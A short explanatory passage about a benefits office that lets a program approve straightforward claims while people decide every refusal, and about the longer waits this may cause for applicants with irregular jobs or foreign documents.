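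An office could also automate only the favourable decisions. A program would approve straightforward claims at once, and a person would have to make every refusal, so nobody would lose a benefit because of a score alone. People with irregular jobs or foreign documents might still wait longer, because the program would classify fewer of their claims as straightforward. The office would therefore need to compare waiting times between groups and give the slower queue enough staff.
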